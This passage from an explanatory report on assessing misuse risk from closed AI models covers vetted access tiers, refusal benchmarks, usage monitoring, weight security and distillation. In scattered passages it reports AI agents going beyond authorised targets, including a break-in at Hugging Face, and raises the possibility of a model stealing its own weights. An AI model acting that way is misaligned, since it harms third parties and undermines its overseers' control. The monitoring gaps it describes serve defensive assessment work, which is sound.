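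The results of a test without safeguards still depend on the product. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which participants used Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours on a scientific problem. In a scenario involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had significant trouble with the product and its tools, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model's abilities. A product that worked better might have produced better results with the same weights. The participants' statements are also weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group would have been.

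A provider can change its service without releasing a new model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic changed Fable 5's service to block about 85% fewer biology requests. The company wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, and it still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology. The change may well have been an improvement, but a test of the service from July would no longer describe what customers could get.

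Misuse risk can also depend on where customers use the model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where it adds safety instructions to each conversation. A developer should therefore test its website and its API separately, and repeat both tests after any large change to the safeguards.

Outsiders can measure both a model's abilities and its safeguards if the developer lets them. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British government institutes so that they could test both.

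### How do vetted users get fewer restrictions?

Defenders need many of the abilities that developers try to keep from attackers, so Anthropic and OpenAI both sell access with fewer restrictions to users they have vetted. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), in April 2026 Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was trying to make its tools widely available to verified defenders.

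By the autumn the two companies' programmes looked more alike. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, introduced in October:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins, developing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
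| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

Individuals applying for Defense Access must show government identification, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Organisations applying for Red Team Access must attest to background checks and device controls, and they provide evidence of their security work. The United States government helps review applications for Specialized Access. Every tier bans extortion and the mass destruction of data, and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time. A security firm needs separate approval to serve its customers, who can't send prompts to the model themselves.

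OpenAI is stricter with its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it rates "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the first customers were a select group within Daybreak Red, and that API requests must come from approved networks by default. Someone who steals a password would therefore also need access to the customer's network.

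OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets that a researcher has authorised. In a test that surrounded the assignment with other, easily breached services, the model went beyond its authorised targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Adding safety instructions reduced the observed rate to zero. This is good evidence about whether the model will go beyond its authorised targets on its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. It is much weaker evidence about misuse by a dishonest user, who could list the victim's network as an authorised target.

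Vetting checks who applicants are and what jobs they do, but an assessor also needs to know how often it fails. A developer could measure this by having outsiders submit invented applications and counting the approvals, as auditors do when they test DNA suppliers. The developer should also count the genuine defenders it turns away.

Accounts approved for reduced safeguards become assets that thieves want. If a programme has 20,000 approved users and criminals take over 1 in 1,000 accounts each year, they get 20 of these accounts a year. A threat profile for a closed model should include at least one attacker who has such an account, and the evaluator should test what that attacker can do with the permissions of the account's tier.

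### Do closed models give fewer harmful answers?

They do when people ask directly, according to a comparison by Scale AI. In September 2026, Oathout and colleagues gave six models 1,849 human-written requests for help with cyber misuse. The requests covered eight kinds of attack work and used 20 tactics to get a model to cooperate. An AI judge counted a response as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on.

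The worst-performing model was open-weight and produced violations for 44% of the requests (about 810). Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1% (fewer than 19 requests). Because the closed models differed so much, an assessor can't judge how safe a model is just from the fact that it is closed.

The comparison measures how readily a model helps more than how useful that help is. A strong model that answers 1% of requests might be more useful to an attacker than a weak one that answers 44%, if the 1% includes the step the attacker couldn't manage. Each test was also a single message, whereas Oathout and colleagues recommend testing sessions with a coding agent. They also advise evaluators to judge whole conversations, because attackers split a job into harmless-looking pieces. Finally, they recommend having experts check whether the result is dangerous,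 because an AI judge may get this wrong.

The 44% is also a poor guide to what a determined person could get from an open-weight model, since anyone can train away its refusals. For closed models, low violation rates could partly reflect overly broad refusals. A model that refused every request would have a violation rate of zero but be useless to defenders. Oathout and colleagues therefore also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, but the violation rates don't include these refusals.

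Their scoring method may be more useful to assessors than the percentages. It scores an answer by what the user would still have to supply after reading it. Someone who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who gets working code only has to find a target. The method therefore shows which assets a harmful answer replaces, and it works for both open and closed models.

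### What can usage records show?

A developer that offers its model only as a service can see some of the actual misuse. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign this way and reported which assets the attackers had built and which they had borrowed. An earlier Anthropic report, from August 2025, described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Assessors can use cases like these to correct a threat profile. For instance, if criminals keep using ordinary coding agents for extortion, an assessor should test that setup before more unusual ones.

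Counting cases is much harder, because misuse is rare among millions of harmless conversations. Suppose a monitor examines 1 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious. It catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Of the roughly 1,090 alerts that result, more than nine in ten are false. If staff close every flagged account, the number of closures will greatly overstate the misuse, and if they investigate only the most obvious alerts, they will count too few cases.

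Developers could estimate how many misusers their monitoring misses by hiring testers to imitate misusers through ordinary accounts. If the monitoring catches 40 of 50 testers, its detection rate is 80%. If it has caught 200 real misusers, there were probably about 250 in total, so it missed about 50. This assumes real misusers are as easy to catch as the testers, which is optimistic for skilled attackers.

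A company's records also cover only its own part of an attack. The attacker who broke into more than 600 firewalls used commercial AI services, and none of their providers would necessarily have seen the whole operation. Someone who plans an attack with a closed model and carries it out with a downloaded one leaves part of the evidence on a private machine. A developer may also delete records before anyone discovers the crime. The Binance theft took five months, so a developer that deleted its records after 30 days would have lost the early ones.

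Published threat reports are also biased because companies choose which cases to describe. A report of a foiled attack makes the company's monitoring look good, but outsiders can't tell how many attacks the company missed, so an absence of reported cases is weak evidence of safety. The reports would be more useful if companies said how long each misuser had been active before detection and what first raised suspicion.

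### How secure are the weights?

Stolen weights turn a closed model into an open one for whoever has them. In a 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND sorted potential thieves into five tiers by the size of the operation they could mount:

| Tier | Typical attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
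| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state, ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND also defined five matching security levels. A company at level 3, for example, can probably stop attackers in the third tier but shouldn't expect to stop those above it.

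Companies have aimed for the middle of this range. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended security roughly at RAND's second level for models that could substantially help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic's 2025 standard for its more dangerous models was meant to stop most criminals, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. Assessors who profile the threat from a leading state should therefore assume that theft is possible and use the results measured without safeguards.

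An AI model, as well as a person, could steal the weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures that could block harmful actions by the company's own models. An assessor who checks only the defences against outsiders would miss theft by a model inside the company.

What a thief can do with the weights depends on the thief's other assets. An amateur who somehow obtained a very large model would struggle to pay for the servers, while a state has its own data centres, programmers and targets. Those most able to steal weights are therefore also most able to use them. A state would probably keep stolen weights secret, so the developer might never learn that it needed to revise its assessment.

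### Can someone copy a model without stealing it?

Distillation lets a rival copy part of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges.

That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A limit on each account would have had little effect, so the developer had to look for patterns across thousands of accounts.

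Copying matters to a misuse assessment because the new model may gain the ability without the safeguards, and the copier may publish its weights. But Anthropic competes with all three companies, and its count of exchanges doesn't show how much their models improved. The companies also have capable researchers. To measure the effect of copying, an evaluator could train a small model on a fixed number of answers from the closed service, then test it on harmless tasks that need similar skills. Repeating this with different numbers of answers would show roughly how many queries a copier needs, and the service's developer could set its alarms well below that number.

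Safeguards affect what someone can copy from a model by collecting its answers. If Fable 5.2 sends a hacking question to Opus 4.8, the copier gets Opus 4.8's answer. Testing the service as sold is therefore a better guide to this risk than testing it without safeguards, at least until someone gets hold of a vetted account.

Harness code can also leak. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, roughly half a million lines, in a routine software release. The leak included no model weights, and people who wanted to run Claude still needed an account. But others can learn from a leaked harness how to manage memory, tools and checking, and they can adapt the code to an open-weight model that has no account checks.

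This was probably a much smaller loss than stolen weights would have been, since good harnesses were already public. OpenAI, for example, deliberately publishes the code of its Codex command-line tool. A developer shouldn't treat a secret harness as a lasting barrier. It should test how much its own harness improves the best open-weight model, because a misuser could combine the two after a leak.

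### Are authorised users the greater danger?

All these precautions assume that the developer is trying to keep misusers out. Some critics think this overlooks people who already have legitimate access. A government may have a contract for the strongest models, and a company's leaders may be able to order a version that never refuses. Securing the weights doesn't stop either group. The critics worry less about terrorists who gain one new ability than about powerful people who use AI to gain much more power, for example by expanding surveillance or staging a coup.

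The threat profile is very different when the potential misuser is an executive or a government agency that already has the weights, the harness, plenty of computing power, expert staff and often access to the target. They don't need to obtain scarce materials or get past a suspicious supplier. They may still lack the cooperation of many people, since a coup or a large surveillance programme has usually needed soldiers, analysts and officials who could refuse. A model that does these people's work may remove that barrier even if it doesn't score unusually well on any test of hacking or biology.

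Technical safeguards still help a little. If the ordinary model refuses to assist with a takeover, an insider needs a helpful-only version, and the developer can restrict who may run one. But these safeguards don't prevent uses that the developer has approved, and they help little if the person giving the order can remove them or dismiss anyone who objects.

Assessors can examine some of this without guessing at anyone's motives. They can ask how many employees can run a version of the model without safeguards, whether one person can approve such use alone, and who reads the records. That should be someone the user can't fire. For government customers, they can ask which safeguards the contract removes and whether anyone outside the agency can inspect its use. Vetting can't replace these checks, because most of these people would pass it immediately.

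States can also cut off everyone else's access. In June 2026, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 days after launch (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic later restored both. When a government closes a service to the public, it and the developer may still be able to use the model.

Restricting public access to a model can reduce misuse by the public while making misuse by those who still have access harder to notice. If only a company and a few agencies use a model, fewer outsiders can discover what it makes possible or prepare for it. The developer should assess its own use of a model before that use begins, even if it never intends to sell access.
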